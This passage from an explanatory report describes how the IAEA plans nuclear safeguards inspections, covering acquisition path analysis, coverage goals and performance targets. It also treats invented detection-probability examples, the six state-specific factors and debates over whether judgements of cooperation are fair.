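The group starts from generic objectives, such as detecting undeclared activities anywhere in the country, which are the same for every state with the same type of agreement. These objectives are too broad to schedule inspections from, so the group carries out an acquisition path analysis, a structured search for the technically plausible sequences of steps by which the state could obtain weapons-usable material. The analysis does not cover building a bomb from that material.

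In 2014 the IAEA gave the example of a country with a declared research reactor and a declared conversion plant, which turns uranium concentrate into the chemical forms that fuel makers need. To obtain plutonium, the country could divert uranium from the conversion plant and make it into targets (pieces of uranium meant to absorb neutrons) in a secret workshop. It could then irradiate the targets in the research reactor to turn some of the uranium into plutonium, and extract the plutonium in a secret reprocessing plant. For each step, the group sets the technical objective of detecting it.

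| Step to detect | Where it happens | Generic objective | Measures that could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion of uranium | Declared conversion plant | Detect diversion of declared material | Material accountancy, inspections |
| Manufacture of targets | Secret workshop | Detect undeclared activities | Open-source research; complementary access if the state has an Additional Protocol |
| Irradiation of targets | Declared research reactor | Detect undeclared production at a declared site | Inspections, checks of the reactor's design |
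| Reprocessing | Secret plant | Detect undeclared activities | Satellite images, open-source research; complementary access if the state has an Additional Protocol |

Path analysis links facilities that the Safeguards Criteria treated separately. Under the Criteria, inspections at the research reactor did not depend on whether the country also had a conversion plant. On this path, the diverted uranium is of little use without a reactor, and the reactor can make unrecorded plutonium only from unrecorded targets. Inspectors need to detect only one of the four steps to expose the plan, so the IAEA can have a good chance of detecting the path even when its chance of detecting any single step is modest.

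A state-level approach also lists the objectives alongside the activities, which the Criteria did not do. If a camera fails or a road closes, staff can then look for another way to detect the same step on the acquisition path.

### How evaluation groups used to decide

A country with a large nuclear industry may have hundreds of acquisition paths, and the IAEA cannot give all of them the same attention. Under the method it described in 2014, each group ranked its technical objectives. The group considered what the state was technically able to do, how close the material was to weapons use, how many paths included the step that the objective covered, and how well the IAEA could detect that step.

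The Secretariat treated a path as plausible if the state could acquire one significant quantity in five years or less, according to *IAEA Safeguards System*, a paper by Bytchkov and Cooley from a dialogue between Russian and American experts. Each group estimated how long its country would need, including the time to develop any technology it lacked. If one group thought that a country could build a reprocessing plant in four years and another thought that a similar country needed six, only the first group would include that path in its analysis.

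Bytchkov and Cooley warned that this dependence on each group's judgement could make the results less objective and less transparent. By the end of 2019 the IAEA had state-level approaches for 132 states, so there were many opportunities for judgements to differ. For the European Commission's research service, Renda, Kim and Cojazzi (2015) had reviewed the proposed methods and historical evidence. They too found that estimates of technical capability and of the time needed to complete a path might be less objective than others had suggested. They recommended a firmer test of technical plausibility, an explicit allowance for each process's difficulty, and an assessment of the uncertainty in the information.

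A ranking also does not set how likely detection should be. An inspector may know that spent fuel has high priority but not whether to aim for a 50 or a 90 per cent chance of noticing a loss. In *Performance Targets for Safeguards Effectiveness at the State Level*, three American officials, Goodman, Adams and Lockwood (2019), argued that the IAEA needed performance targets to set the frequency and intensity of its inspections and to check afterwards whether they had been effective. They added that clear targets could reduce concerns about discrimination if based on genuine measures of effectiveness. IAEA staff already used the term. Renis, Radecki and Morizot (2016), in *Developing a State-Level Safeguards Approach*, described performance targets as the goals that verification activities should meet. But Bytchkov and Cooley still listed setting them as work to be done.

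### The procedure finalised in 2024

The Secretariat began a project in 2019 to make the groups' work more consistent, and in 2024 it finalised a new internal procedure. So far the procedure covers only states with the broader conclusion. Its main innovation is a common way of measuring how long an acquisition path would take.

Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the Secretariat define a model undeclared facility, an imaginary secret plant with standard times for processing one significant quantity. They also specified the industrial infrastructure, essential equipment, knowledge and technology that a state would need to build and run such plants. Russia and Brazil took part, so the standard did not come only from governments that favoured more intrusive safeguards.

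An evaluation group now uses a standard processing time for a secret reprocessing plant, instead of imagining a plant and guessing how fast it would work, and assesses whether the country has what the plant would require. Two analysts may still disagree about whether a country's chemical industry is advanced enough, but they can compare it with the same list of requirements. For declared facilities, the IAEA uses technical features, such as a reactor's power, to estimate how long misuse would take. Power limits how quickly a reactor can produce plutonium, so a small research reactor might need years to make an amount that a large one could make in months.

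The group adds up the time each path takes and places the path in one of the IAEA's three categories. A near-term path takes at most two years, a medium-term path two to five, and a long-term path at least five. Broad categories suit rough estimates, since a path estimated at three years stays in the same category if the true figure is four. But if the group estimates 25 months when the true figure is 23, it will classify a near-term path as medium term and may set too low a goal for detecting it.

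The Secretariat then sets a path coverage goal for each path, which is the level of detection it wants for the path as a whole. The goal is higher for shorter paths and for paths that involve sensitive steps, such as diverting separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or misusing an enrichment or reprocessing plant. It also depends on the state's safeguards agreement and on the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about the state. The IAEA says this allows it "to differentiate between States without discrimination", because it applies the same departmental standards to each of them. It has not published the goals, so a government cannot check whether its country received the right one.

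To meet the coverage goals, the group sets a performance target for each technical objective. Its internal instructions are to consider which measures are effective and how efficiently inspectors can carry them out. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes an IAEA software tool that a group can use to analyse paths, apply the coverage goals in a standard way and set the targets. The tool also calculates the minimum frequency and intensity of the measures needed to meet those targets.

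| Decision | Earlier practice | Procedure finalised in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| How long a secret plant would take | Each group's own judgement | Standard processing times and a common list of requirements |
| Which paths receive attention | Those of five years or less, by priority | All paths in the analysis, with higher goals for shorter and more sensitive ones |
| How much detection is enough | Priorities for technical objectives | Departmental coverage goals, met through performance targets |
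| How staff do the calculation | Methods and guidance that left much to the group | Common software |

### An invented example with numbers

The real targets are secret, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the country with the conversion plant and the research reactor also has a power reactor, whose spent fuel contains plutonium. The country could divert some of that fuel, reprocess it secretly and convert the plutonium to metal. The IAEA has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the diversion, and a 20 per cent chance of detecting each of the two secret steps.

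If the three detections are independent, the chance of missing all of them is the product of the separate chances of a miss. The chance of detecting the path is therefore:

1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

If the coverage goal is 0.80, the plan falls short, but the group could reach the goal by checking the spent fuel more thoroughly. The chance of missing the diversion would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.31 (0.2 ÷ 0.64), so the performance target for detecting it would rise to about 0.69.

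The IAEA could also search harder for secret reprocessing. Raising the chance of detecting it from 0.2 to 0.5 would bring the path's overall detection probability to exactly 0.80 without any change at the power reactor. This would also help with the research-reactor path, since both paths need a reprocessing plant. If the IAEA's chances of detecting the four steps on that path are 0.2 for the diversion of uranium, 0.1 for target manufacture, 0.5 for irradiation and 0.2 for reprocessing, the path has a detection probability of about 0.71. The better search would raise it to 0.82. A measure that covers several paths can therefore be more useful than one that covers a single path very well.

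Planners can calculate what a better check of spent fuel would achieve because they know how many fuel assemblies there are, but they have no similar way to work out how many more satellite images would raise the chance of finding a hidden plant from 20 to 50 per cent. A group that has to justify its plan with numbers may therefore prefer more inspections at declared sites, even when searching for secret ones would be more useful.

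By the same arithmetic, two identical reactors can receive different inspections solely because of the estimates of what each country could build. A second country might have the same power reactor but a weaker chemical industry, so that the spent-fuel path would take four years instead of eighteen months. If the Secretariat set the coverage goal for that path at 0.60 and the chances of detecting the secret steps were the same, inspectors there would need only a 37.5 per cent chance of detecting the diversion. If each reactor has 100 spent fuel assemblies and two of them contain a significant quantity of plutonium, the sampling formula gives about 44 assemblies to check in the country with the stronger industry and 21 in the other.

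### When detections are not independent

Multiplying the chances of missing each step is correct only if missing one does not make missing another more likely. This condition can easily fail for secret activities. If the country reprocesses the fuel and converts the plutonium in the same underground building, and analysts rely on the same satellite images to find both activities, they will probably find both or neither.

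In the extreme case, the two 20 per cent chances count as one, and the detection probability for the spent-fuel path is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.60 instead of 0.68. If the group raises the target for spent fuel to 0.69, the path reaches only 0.75, below the goal of 0.80. To meet the goal, the group would have to raise the spent-fuel target to 0.75, and it would know this only if it had noticed that the two searches depended on the same images. Different kinds of evidence, such as environmental samples and trade records, give better protection than several analyses of one source.

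Dependence can also help the inspectors, a benefit that simple multiplication leaves out. A discrepancy in the fuel records that is too small to count as detection might lead analysts to look more closely at a suspicious building. State evaluation groups can make such connections because they see all the information about a country.

The formula also leaves out timing and false alarms. Detecting the conversion of plutonium to metal may leave other governments only weeks to respond, while detecting the diversion of spent fuel may leave them a year or more, yet both count equally towards the 0.80. Adding checks to a path makes cheating harder to hide, but it also makes an honest country more likely to have to explain a false alarm. With three independent checks, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 14 per cent.

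### From targets to a schedule

Once the group has its performance targets, it chooses among the measures the state's agreement allows. It tries to find more than one measure for each technical objective so it can compare their costs. It also combines tasks. During one visit to the research reactor, for example, inspectors can check the fuel and look for signs that someone has irradiated undeclared targets. If the conversion plant is nearby, they may be able to inspect it on the same trip.

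For secret steps, the group relies on complementary access and on work at headquarters, such as collecting and analysing published information. Staff also reassess the country's ability to develop enrichment, reactors and reprocessing, at intervals that depend on the performance targets. The meaning of a performance target therefore seems to vary somewhat. The IAEA's glossary gives the example of a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain period. But *Establishing Antineutrino-Based Safeguards for Advanced Nuclear Reactors Using the State-Level Concept* (Dunbrack, Bravo and Erickson, 2023) quotes a European course text saying that staff cannot easily specify or calculate such targets, and instead tailor their analysis at headquarters to each state. The target can determine how many items to measure at a declared store, but for a hidden plant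 it may determine little more than how often staff look for one.

The group's draft goes through several levels of senior management and a committee of the Department of Safeguards before the department's head, a Deputy Director General, approves it. During this process, the Secretariat consults the national or regional safeguards authority, especially about inspections and their practical arrangements. Bytchkov and Cooley note that the finished document is internal, so even the state it concerns cannot read it. A government may therefore know how often inspectors will come but not which acquisition path they are trying to cover.

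The group then writes an annual implementation plan, a schedule of safeguards activities for one calendar year. For the imaginary country, it might include a yearly stocktaking at the conversion plant, two random inspections at the research reactor, one visit under complementary access and a review of new satellite images every few months. If inspectors find an anomaly, they investigate it in addition to the planned work.

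The state's agreement still limits routine inspections, but for some types of facility the maximum is often much higher than the IAEA needs, so the agency's internal targets usually matter more than the legal limit. At the end of the year, staff assess whether they carried out all the planned activities and whether these met the technical objectives to the planned level.

### A formal version of path analysis

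A group led by researchers at Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany has shown how the IAEA could derive such targets mathematically. *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues, 2016) applies the group's model to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. According to the paper, the group developed the model at the request of a programme through which member states support the IAEA. Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues (2015) gave a fuller account in the *Journal of Nuclear Materials Management*, with a case study of an invented country that has a complex civil nuclear industry.

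The model represents a country as a network. The points are forms of nuclear material, such as natural uranium or spent fuel, and the links are ways of turning one form into another. A link can involve diverting material from a declared facility, misusing a declared facility, processing material in a secret plant or importing it without declaring it. If a country has no enrichment plant, the analyst removes the links for misusing one but keeps those for secret enrichment, because any country might attempt it.

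Experts grade each link from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost, and the analyst averages the three grades. Software then finds every path to weapons-usable material and adds up the averages along each one. A low total means an attractive path. In the case study, the software found 2,060 paths, and the researchers chose 21 of them for closer analysis.

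The last stage treats inspection as a game between the state and the IAEA. The state can comply or choose an acquisition path, and the IAEA can choose which steps to try to detect and how much to spend on them. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. A good inspection plan makes compliance the state's best choice in equilibrium, and the model can search for the cheapest such plan.

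The calculation of a target for one path is fairly simple. Suppose that success on the path is worth d to the state, getting caught costs it b, and the IAEA detects the attempt with probability P. The state's expected gain is d(1 − P) − bP. This falls to zero when:

P = d / (d + b)

The researchers set d at 1 for the most attractive path and lower for the others, in proportion to how unattractive they are. Following the IAEA's traditional figure for sensitive facilities, they required 90 per cent detection on the most attractive path, which makes b equal to 1/9. The targets for the 21 paths ranged from 64 to 90 per cent. The last column in the table below gives the detection probability each step would need if detection were equally likely at every step on the path and independent between steps.

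| Path in the case study | Steps | Value of success (d) | Target for the path | Detection needed per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly import highly enriched uranium | 1 | 1.00 | 90% | 90% |
| Divert low-enriched uranium and misuse a declared enrichment plant | 2 | 0.78 | 88% | 65% |
| Start from uranium resources, then use a chain of secret and declared plants to make plutonium | 8 | 0.19 | 64% | 12% |

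A long path is much easier to cover because the state has to avoid detection at every step. The most demanding target applies to a secret import, which has only one step and no declared facility where inspectors could look for it. The case study's results also depended heavily on the assumed probability of detecting secret activities, which nobody knows how to measure.

Listner, Canty and colleagues proposed four ways to estimate the probability of detecting activity at a secret plant in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*. The IAEA could assume that a full set of measures works as well against secret plants as against diversion at declared ones, but nobody could test this assumption. It could count how often it had detected or missed past violations, but there have been few. It could estimate the errors at each stage of collecting and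 analysing information, though it would still need figures for every stage. Or it could use Bayes' theorem to calculate how strongly particular evidence points to a secret plant, but it would then have to state how likely such a plant was before seeing the evidence. None of these methods gives a number that could support a precise comparison between countries.

In the model, the 90 per cent figure assumes that b is 1/9, which means that the state values success nine times as much as it fears getting caught. If it feared detection as much as it valued success, a 50 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter it even from the most attractive path. Governments surely differ in this, since sanctions would hurt some much more than others. But to give each country its own value of b, the IAEA would have to judge its government's motives.

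### Whether capability can be judged without intentions

The IAEA excludes such judgements, saying that path analysis is a technical method and does not consider whether a state intends to follow any path. This rule makes sense partly because capability is usually a more stable basis for planning than intent. A government's plans can change after an election or a coup, while a reprocessing plant takes years to build. The Secretariat also needs the cooperation of the governments it inspects, and stating in a document that one member is more likely to cheat than another would amount to an accusation.

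In practice, leaving intentions out means assuming that every state has the same ones. The analyst supposes that any state might want weapons-usable material and asks how fast it could get it. Listner and colleagues faced the same choice when they discussed Bayes' theorem, and wrote that a non-discriminatory method would have to start with the same probability of cheating for every state, "although this hardly reflects reality".

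The drawback of this assumption is that an advanced country that almost nobody suspects needs substantial coverage because it has many short paths, while a determined government with a weaker industry may have lower goals. The broader conclusion partly corrects this, because the IAEA can set lower goals where it has found no sign of undeclared activities. The IAEA bases that correction on what inspectors have been able to establish about a country, so it does not have to judge what the country's leaders want.

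Intentions are harder to keep out of the estimates of time. How fast a country could build a secret plant depends on how much its government would spend, what risks it would accept for its workers and whether another country would help. In its crash effort of 1990, for example, Iraq tried to move much faster than it ordinarily would have. The model undeclared facility avoids part of this problem by using the same processing time for every country. This makes the estimates consistent, but they can still be wrong for a particular country. Renda and colleagues recommended guidance on factors missing from the IAEA's list that might affect how long a path takes.

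Beliefs about a country's intentions can also influence how staff interpret ambiguous evidence. If a country buys equipment that is useful both for making medical isotopes and for reprocessing, analysts must decide whether the medical explanation is credible, and they may accept it more readily from a government they trust. Common procedures and internal review can reduce this bias but cannot remove it. So although the IAEA can apply its coverage goals without judging intentions, it has more difficulty keeping such judgements out of the technical assessment on which the goals depend.

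### The narrower analysis for other agreements

The IAEA uses diversion path analysis for nuclear-weapon states with voluntary offer agreements and for the three states with item-specific agreements. Staff consider only how someone could remove material from a safeguarded facility or, under an item-specific agreement, misuse the facility or other listed items. They do not search for hidden plants elsewhere in the country, because these agreements do not cover the state's whole nuclear industry.

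At a research reactor under an item-specific agreement, for example, the IAEA lists four paths. An operator could divert fresh fuel, fuel from the core or spent fuel, or could secretly irradiate targets to make plutonium. At an enrichment plant that a nuclear-weapon state has offered for inspection, someone could remove the natural uranium that enters the plant, the enriched product, the depleted uranium left over or material from the enrichment process itself. Each path becomes a technical objective, as in acquisition path analysis, but the state-level approach for these states is a collection of separate plans for facilities and other listed items.

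The difference makes legal and practical sense. The five nuclear-weapon states already have weapons and may keep military nuclear programmes outside safeguards, so looking for their quickest route to a first bomb would serve little purpose. In India, Israel and Pakistan, inspectors have no mandate to ask what happens at unlisted plants.

As a result, technical capability affects inspections less in some of the most technically capable countries. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, a strong chemical industry can shorten the path from spent fuel to plutonium and lead to more checks at a power reactor. In a nuclear-weapon state, staff consider how someone could withdraw material from the selected facility, but not the country's wider ability to build secret plants. The IAEA has not yet applied the procedure finalised in 2024 to either group. It plans first to adapt the procedure for the remaining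 states with comprehensive agreements, then to assess how it might work for the others.

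## The six state-specific factors

The IAEA tailors inspections to each country using six characteristics, including technical capability, which it calls state-specific factors. *Russia's Safeguards Problem* (Hibbs, 2012) reports that Russia asked for a list of these factors in September 2012. The Secretariat supplied one the following August in *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (IAEA, 2013). A year later, the IAEA described the list as exhaustive, which means that staff may not add a seventh factor.

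| Factor | Main evidence | Where it enters | Effect on inspection effort | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement and yearly conclusion | Legal texts, the IAEA's yearly report | Objectives, choice of measures, yearly plan | Lower with the broader conclusion | Yes |
| Nuclear fuel cycle and technical capability | State reports, other states' export declarations, scientific publications | Path analysis, technical objectives | Higher where paths are short | Partly |
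| Quality of the state's accounting system | National inspections, measurement quality, audits | Yearly plan, evaluation of results | Lower if strong, sometimes higher if weak | Partly |
| Feasibility of certain measures | National law, equipment, travel conditions | Choice of measures, yearly plan | Often fewer visits where feasible | Mostly |
| Cooperation | Dates of reports and visas, access, answers to questions | Yearly plan, conduct of inspections | Lower if good, higher if poor | Very little |
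| The IAEA's past experience in the state | Field conditions, unresolved anomalies, reporting record | Choice of measures, yearly plan, evaluation of results | Either | Very little |

Some of these factors are as old as comprehensive safeguards. The 1971 model agreement's criteria for how often inspectors come and how much they check include the effectiveness of the national accounting system and the characteristics of the state's fuel cycle. The legal basis for considering cooperation is weaker, because the clause the IAEA cites obliges the state and the agency to cooperate but does not connect cooperation with the number of inspections. The IAEA's 2014 explanation cites no clause for considering past experience. The model agreement's list of criteria is open-ended, so the IAEA can lawfully consider other things, but a government has a better textual argument against the use of cooperation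 or past experience than against the use of its fuel cycle.

*Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2020), a study from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, reports that governments mostly accepted the use of three of the factors: the state's safeguards agreement, its fuel cycle and the feasibility of safeguards measures. They argued over the other three, which were the state's nuclear accounting system, its cooperation with the IAEA and the IAEA's past experience in the state.

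### Agreements and equipment

Every year, the IAEA publishes which agreement each state has and whether the state holds the broader conclusion. Cooley and Moran's *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards* (2018) points out that the broader conclusion allows a longer timeliness goal for spent fuel and may also lead the IAEA to accept a lower probability of detecting diversion of that fuel.

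In *Examining Inspection Frequency under the State-Level Concept* (2018), Jarman, Schanfein and Otto proposed basing the interval between inspections on both the time a state would need to obtain nuclear material and the time it would need to make a weapon from it. They tested the idea on imaginary states, from one with only a research reactor to one with a complete nuclear industry.

The feasibility of a measure is also fairly easy to establish. At the end of 2013, the IAEA had remote monitoring in 123 facilities, and in the year to June 2025 it approved its routine use at light-water reactors in the United Arab Emirates. But some countries' laws forbid sending monitoring data abroad. Under another measure, the "mailbox" declaration, an operator regularly deposits records of its work that it cannot later change. Inspectors can arrive without warning and compare the plant with the latest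 entry. Unannounced inspections are harder to arrange if the plant is a day's drive from an international airport.

The IAEA first decides whether a measure would help, then asks the state whether the measure can be put into practice. If it can't, staff choose another way to meet the same objective. A government that refuses remote monitoring for legal reasons or to protect commercial secrets may therefore receive more visits to replace the information that monitoring would have provided, even if nobody at the IAEA thinks worse of it for refusing.

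### Capability and national accounts

A state's fuel cycle is only partly visible from outside. Other governments usually know how many power reactors a country has, but they may disagree about whether it could build a reprocessing plant. The IAEA combines the state's own reports with scientific publications and other states' declarations of exports and joint research. If it judges that a country could build a centrifuge plant, it might give higher priority to detecting the production or import of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Russia accepted capability as a factor more readily than cooperation, but still wanted to know how the IAEA would obtain the information.

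The accounting factor concerns the national or regional authority that tracks nuclear material and reports it to the IAEA. IAEA staff consider whether the authority does its own inspections and has its own measuring equipment, whether operators' quality systems meet standards such as ISO 9001, and whether the reported measurements are as precise as international target values require. An outsider could check an ISO certificate but not the measurements, because the IAEA keeps accounting data confidential.

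A strong authority saves the IAEA work. In Europe, the IAEA inspects jointly with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, and the two share equipment and training. But a national authority is part of the government that might be cheating. Cooley and Moran write that the IAEA must assume such an authority would be complicit in any diversion by the state. They add that the agency had not yet found a way to use national inspection records to save effort without making safeguards less effective. Good national accounts therefore reduce the risk of honest mistakes much more than the risk of diversion by the state.

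Some governments complained that this factor discriminates against developing countries, which are less likely to have advanced accounting systems. According to VCDNP, one state that was about to move to integrated safeguards feared losing both the lighter inspections and its broader conclusion. This did not happen. The IAEA says it uses the factor to find savings, and it offers training and advisory missions, the first of which took place in 2004.

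The complaint is still partly right. Cooley and Moran accept that inspectors may have to do more at a plant if the national authority cannot ensure that its reports are correct. A poor country can therefore receive heavier inspections than a rich one for reasons unrelated to its honesty. The difference has a good technical reason, because inspectors can rely less on inaccurate records. A government can reduce the difference by accepting help.

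### Cooperation and past experience

After governments asked what "cooperation" meant, the IAEA listed five things: whether the state submits timely and complete reports, gives inspectors access, responds to questions and anomalies, accepts inspectors and issues their visas, and grants them the required legal privileges. The IAEA also counts its own conduct, such as how promptly it sends inspection results to the state.

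Past experience is a more varied category that includes weather damage to electronics, frequent power cuts, delays in shipping samples, unresolved anomalies and a history of punctual reporting. A government may have no control over some of these. VCDNP gives the example of Libya, which lost its broader conclusion for 2019 because inspectors could not reach every location under safeguards during the civil war. The IAEA had to account for the same danger when planning the following year's inspections.

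VCDNP argues that time stamps make cooperation measurable. The IAEA can record when a report arrived, how long a government took to answer a question and whether it issued a visa. The state can use its own copies of the correspondence to contest a false claim. But other governments cannot see most of the dates, and the dates do not show why a reply was late. If two countries each take six weeks to answer a question about missing fuel, IAEA staff might attribute one delay to a small, overworked office and the other to concealment.

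### The search for metrics

Cooley and Moran, who worked at the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons site, looked for quantitative measures of the accounting, cooperation and experience factors. They concluded that the general characteristics "cannot be meaningfully quantified", but they proposed indicators for some of the parts.

For access, they list 13 things to assess. These include whether inspectors can travel to a plant without delay, whether a crane operator is available to move fuel, and whether inspectors can take their notes and equipment away. Staff would place the state's practice for each on a four-level scale:

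1. other states should copy the practice;
2. the practice allows effective and efficient safeguards;
3. the practice makes safeguards less efficient;
4. the practice makes safeguards less effective.

A second four-level scale rates overall access. Each level corresponds to what the IAEA should do next: recommend the state's practice to others, do nothing, consult the state about improvements, or offer assistance such as training.

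For the past experience factor, Cooley and Moran propose a worksheet of yes-or-no questions that records the reason for each change to the inspection plan. If inspectors cannot reach every region of a country, for example, staff record what other checks could meet the same objective, and whether to change the plan for the whole state or for one facility.

Cooley and Moran advise against combining the grades into one score for each state. The indicators differ in importance, so staff would have to weight them, and the right weights would depend on each country's nuclear industry. Suppose country X has a grade of 1 for access and 4 for reports, and country Y has 3 for both, with lower grades meaning more cooperation. With equal weights, X averages 2.5 and Y averages 3, so X looks more cooperative. If reports count three times as much as access, X averages 3.25 and Y looks more cooperative.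 Cooley and Moran expected such weights to reflect cultural and political influences, and they thought a ranking could cause immediate controversy. Inspectors also wouldn't learn from it what to do differently.

The indicators reduce the role of judgement but do not eliminate it. Staff can count the days an inspector waited to enter a plant, but they still have to decide whether the wait made the inspection merely inefficient or also ineffective. A two-day delay could be harmless at a store with intact seals but serious at a plant where an operator could have moved material.

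Cooley and Moran also limit what the three factors may affect. Poor cooperation by a state does not change the routes by which it could obtain weapons material, the technical objectives or the performance targets. Inspectors may need to examine more records, take more measurements or stay longer to reach the same target. On this account, inspectors can do the extra work needed to make up for a late report, but they cannot raise the target as a penalty.

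### Whether cooperation can reward allies

Critics fear that "cooperation" will mean political friendliness. IAEA staff might excuse delays by a friendly government but treat the same delays by an unfriendly one as a warning sign. They might also hold a state's insistence on its legal rights against it. For example, a comprehensive safeguards agreement lets a state object to particular inspectors, yet the IAEA counts accepting inspectors as cooperation. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. The IAEA's Director General condemned the decision as a serious obstacle to inspections, but acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted it.

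A state's right to reject inspectors would mean little if using it once led the IAEA to judge the state uncooperative. But if a government rejects the inspectors who know its enrichment plants best, the IAEA loses expertise it needs and may have to do more work. The IAEA should plan for that loss without treating the refusal as evidence of a hidden programme.

Voluntary measures raise a similar problem. Cooley and Moran exclude the decision to accept an Additional Protocol, which is voluntary, from their measure of cooperation. But under past experience they give credit to states that do more than their agreements require, and they would let the IAEA drop other checks in return. So a state that only meets its obligations isn't rated lower on cooperation, but it can still receive more inspections than one that volunteers. This is fair if the voluntary measure does the same job as the inspection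 it replaces. For example, if an operator attaches an IAEA electronic seal to a fuel container before shipping it, inspectors may not have to be there. It would be unfair to cut inspections in return for general goodwill, because goodwill doesn't help inspectors verify where the fuel is.

The IAEA answers the charge of favouritism by saying that it assesses the factors from facts and does not use them to grade states. Its 2013 report excludes "political or other extraneous considerations". The IAEA judges cooperation by the duties in each state's agreement, which often have deadlines. This makes it harder to invent a failure to cooperate, but it does not determine how much extra inspection a real failure deserves.

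IAEA staff also discuss the relevant factors with the state, both while preparing its state-level approach and while carrying it out. A government can use these talks to correct a wrong date or explain a delay. But the government sees only the parts of the plan that staff choose to discuss, so it cannot check how they weighed its explanation. A departmental committee reviews new approaches. Its members see plans for many countries, so they are better placed than any one government to notice unequal treatment, but they belong to the department whose work they review.

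The IAEA also sought advice from outside that department, from the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, an expert body that advises the Director General. The group considered the six factors in 2012 and 2013 and, according to the IAEA, advised on how to use them objectively and stressed non-discrimination. Its advice supports the design of the system, but it predates most of the IAEA's state-level approaches, so it is not evidence that staff have since applied the factors evenly.

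Bytchkov and Cooley thought it was still unclear how the IAEA assesses the factors and applies them to a particular state. They recommended that the agency analyse its use of the factors when it evaluates its own effectiveness, and report the results to member states. By then the IAEA had revised its internal template for evaluating states to cover the factors explicitly. This lets reviewers inside the agency, but not governments, compare how different teams used them.

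Inspection data from the early years provide some indirect evidence against widespread favouritism. Robertson (2016), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Approach to Allocation of Safeguards Resources*, used IAEA data for 2013 and 2014 and found that the size of a state's safeguarded nuclear industry explained much of the variation in inspection days. If political friendship had strongly influenced inspections, the relationship with size would probably have been weaker. But in those years the IAEA still relied mainly on the Safeguards Criteria, so the result is only weak evidence of how it has used the factors since.

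Poor cooperation may also have a larger effect than Cooley and Moran's limit suggests. They write that a number of states with an Additional Protocol lack the broader conclusion because the IAEA found serious deficiencies in their cooperation. VCDNP stresses that none of the factors is a minimum requirement for the conclusion, but a state that does not answer questions can leave the evaluation unfinished. Cooperation is one of the hardest factors to check, yet it can affect the yearly conclusion, which is part of the easiest factor to look up and does change the targets.

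### A hypothetical comparison of two countries

Suppose that countries A and B each have one power reactor of the same design, with 100 spent fuel assemblies in its pond. Two assemblies together contain a significant quantity of plutonium. Both countries have a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA considers their technical capabilities equal. Country A has the broader conclusion, allows remote monitoring and sends its reports on time. Country B does worse on both monitoring and reporting, and the IAEA is still evaluating it. The numbers below are invented, except for the detection levels and timeliness goals.

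Under a common facility rule, inspectors visit each reactor four times a year, including one stocktaking. On each visit, one inspector spends a day checking records and cameras. At the stocktaking, the inspector also measures enough assemblies to have a 50 per cent chance of detecting that two are missing. The sampling formula gives 30 assemblies, which take two more days at 15 a day. Each country therefore starts with four visits and six inspector-days.

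The broader conclusion lets the IAEA extend the timeliness goal in country A from three months to a year and, in this example, lower the detection probability to 20 per cent. The inspector now measures 11 assemblies in one day. One random visit replaces the three interim ones, so country A receives two visits a year, totalling three inspector-days.

The other factors change the inspections further. With remote monitoring, country A needs a random visit only every second year. Its accounting authority also owns an instrument that IAEA inspectors can test and share, which saves the agency money but no time. Country B sends its reports late and with errors, so inspectors spend an extra day at the stocktaking and make a one-day visit to resolve the discrepancies. Past inspections have also shown that the water in its pond is cloudy, so inspectors cannot use their usual viewing device and need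 a slower method, which adds two days.

The table gives the running total after each factor.

| Factor | Country A, per year | Country B, per year | Could the governments have predicted the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common starting point | 4 visits, 6 days | 4 visits, 6 days | No difference |
| Agreement and conclusion | 2 visits, 3 days | 4 visits, 6 days | Fewer visits, yes; the lower detection level, no |
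| Technical capability | No change | No change | No difference, but neither could confirm that the IAEA had judged them equal |
| Accounting system | No change | No change | Yes, because A agreed to share its instrument |
| Remote monitoring | 1.5 visits, 2.5 days | No change | Yes, in direction; B knew it did not allow it |
| Cooperation | No change | 5 visits, 8 days | Extra work, yes; the amount, no |
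| Past experience | No change | 5 visits, 10 days | Yes, once inspectors had reported the cloudy water |

Country B has four times as many inspector-days as country A for the same reactor and fuel. It can remove four of its ten days by sending correct reports on time and cleaning the pond. That would return it to four visits and six days, still more than twice country A's total. Most of the remaining difference comes from the broader conclusion, and country B cannot know when the IAEA will finish its evaluation.

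Bias would also matter most there. If staff overstated how serious the late reports were and doubled the extra work, country B would have two more inspector-days, and its government could ask what the inspectors had done with them. If staff let an evaluation drag on because they distrusted the government, country B would lose the three-day reduction every year. Its government could see that the conclusion was missing, but it could not compare its file with those of countries that had received one.

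## Outside information and the yearly judgement on each state

While a country waits for the broader conclusion, the IAEA's state evaluation group for that country is still comparing the government's declarations, the results of the agency's inspections and laboratory work, and information from outside sources. This outside information includes satellite images, trade data, publications and material from other governments. Intelligence from governments makes up very little of the total, but it causes the most disputes because it often comes from the country's rivals.

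### Declarations, inspections and outside sources

In 2014 the IAEA wrote that declarations and its own safeguards work supplied the great majority of its information. Each year it received about 700,000 entries in nuclear accounting reports and about 2,100 declarations under Additional Protocols, but only about 150 reports of nuclear-related orders that suppliers had refused.

IAEA analysts read scientific journals, patents, company websites and the trade press, and buy satellite images from about 20 suppliers. Governments, organisations and individuals also volunteer information about other countries, which the IAEA calls third-party information. It might concern an attempt to buy centrifuge parts, or come from a government's spies. The IAEA told its Board in 1991 that it used such information, 13 years before it began to speak of a state-level concept.

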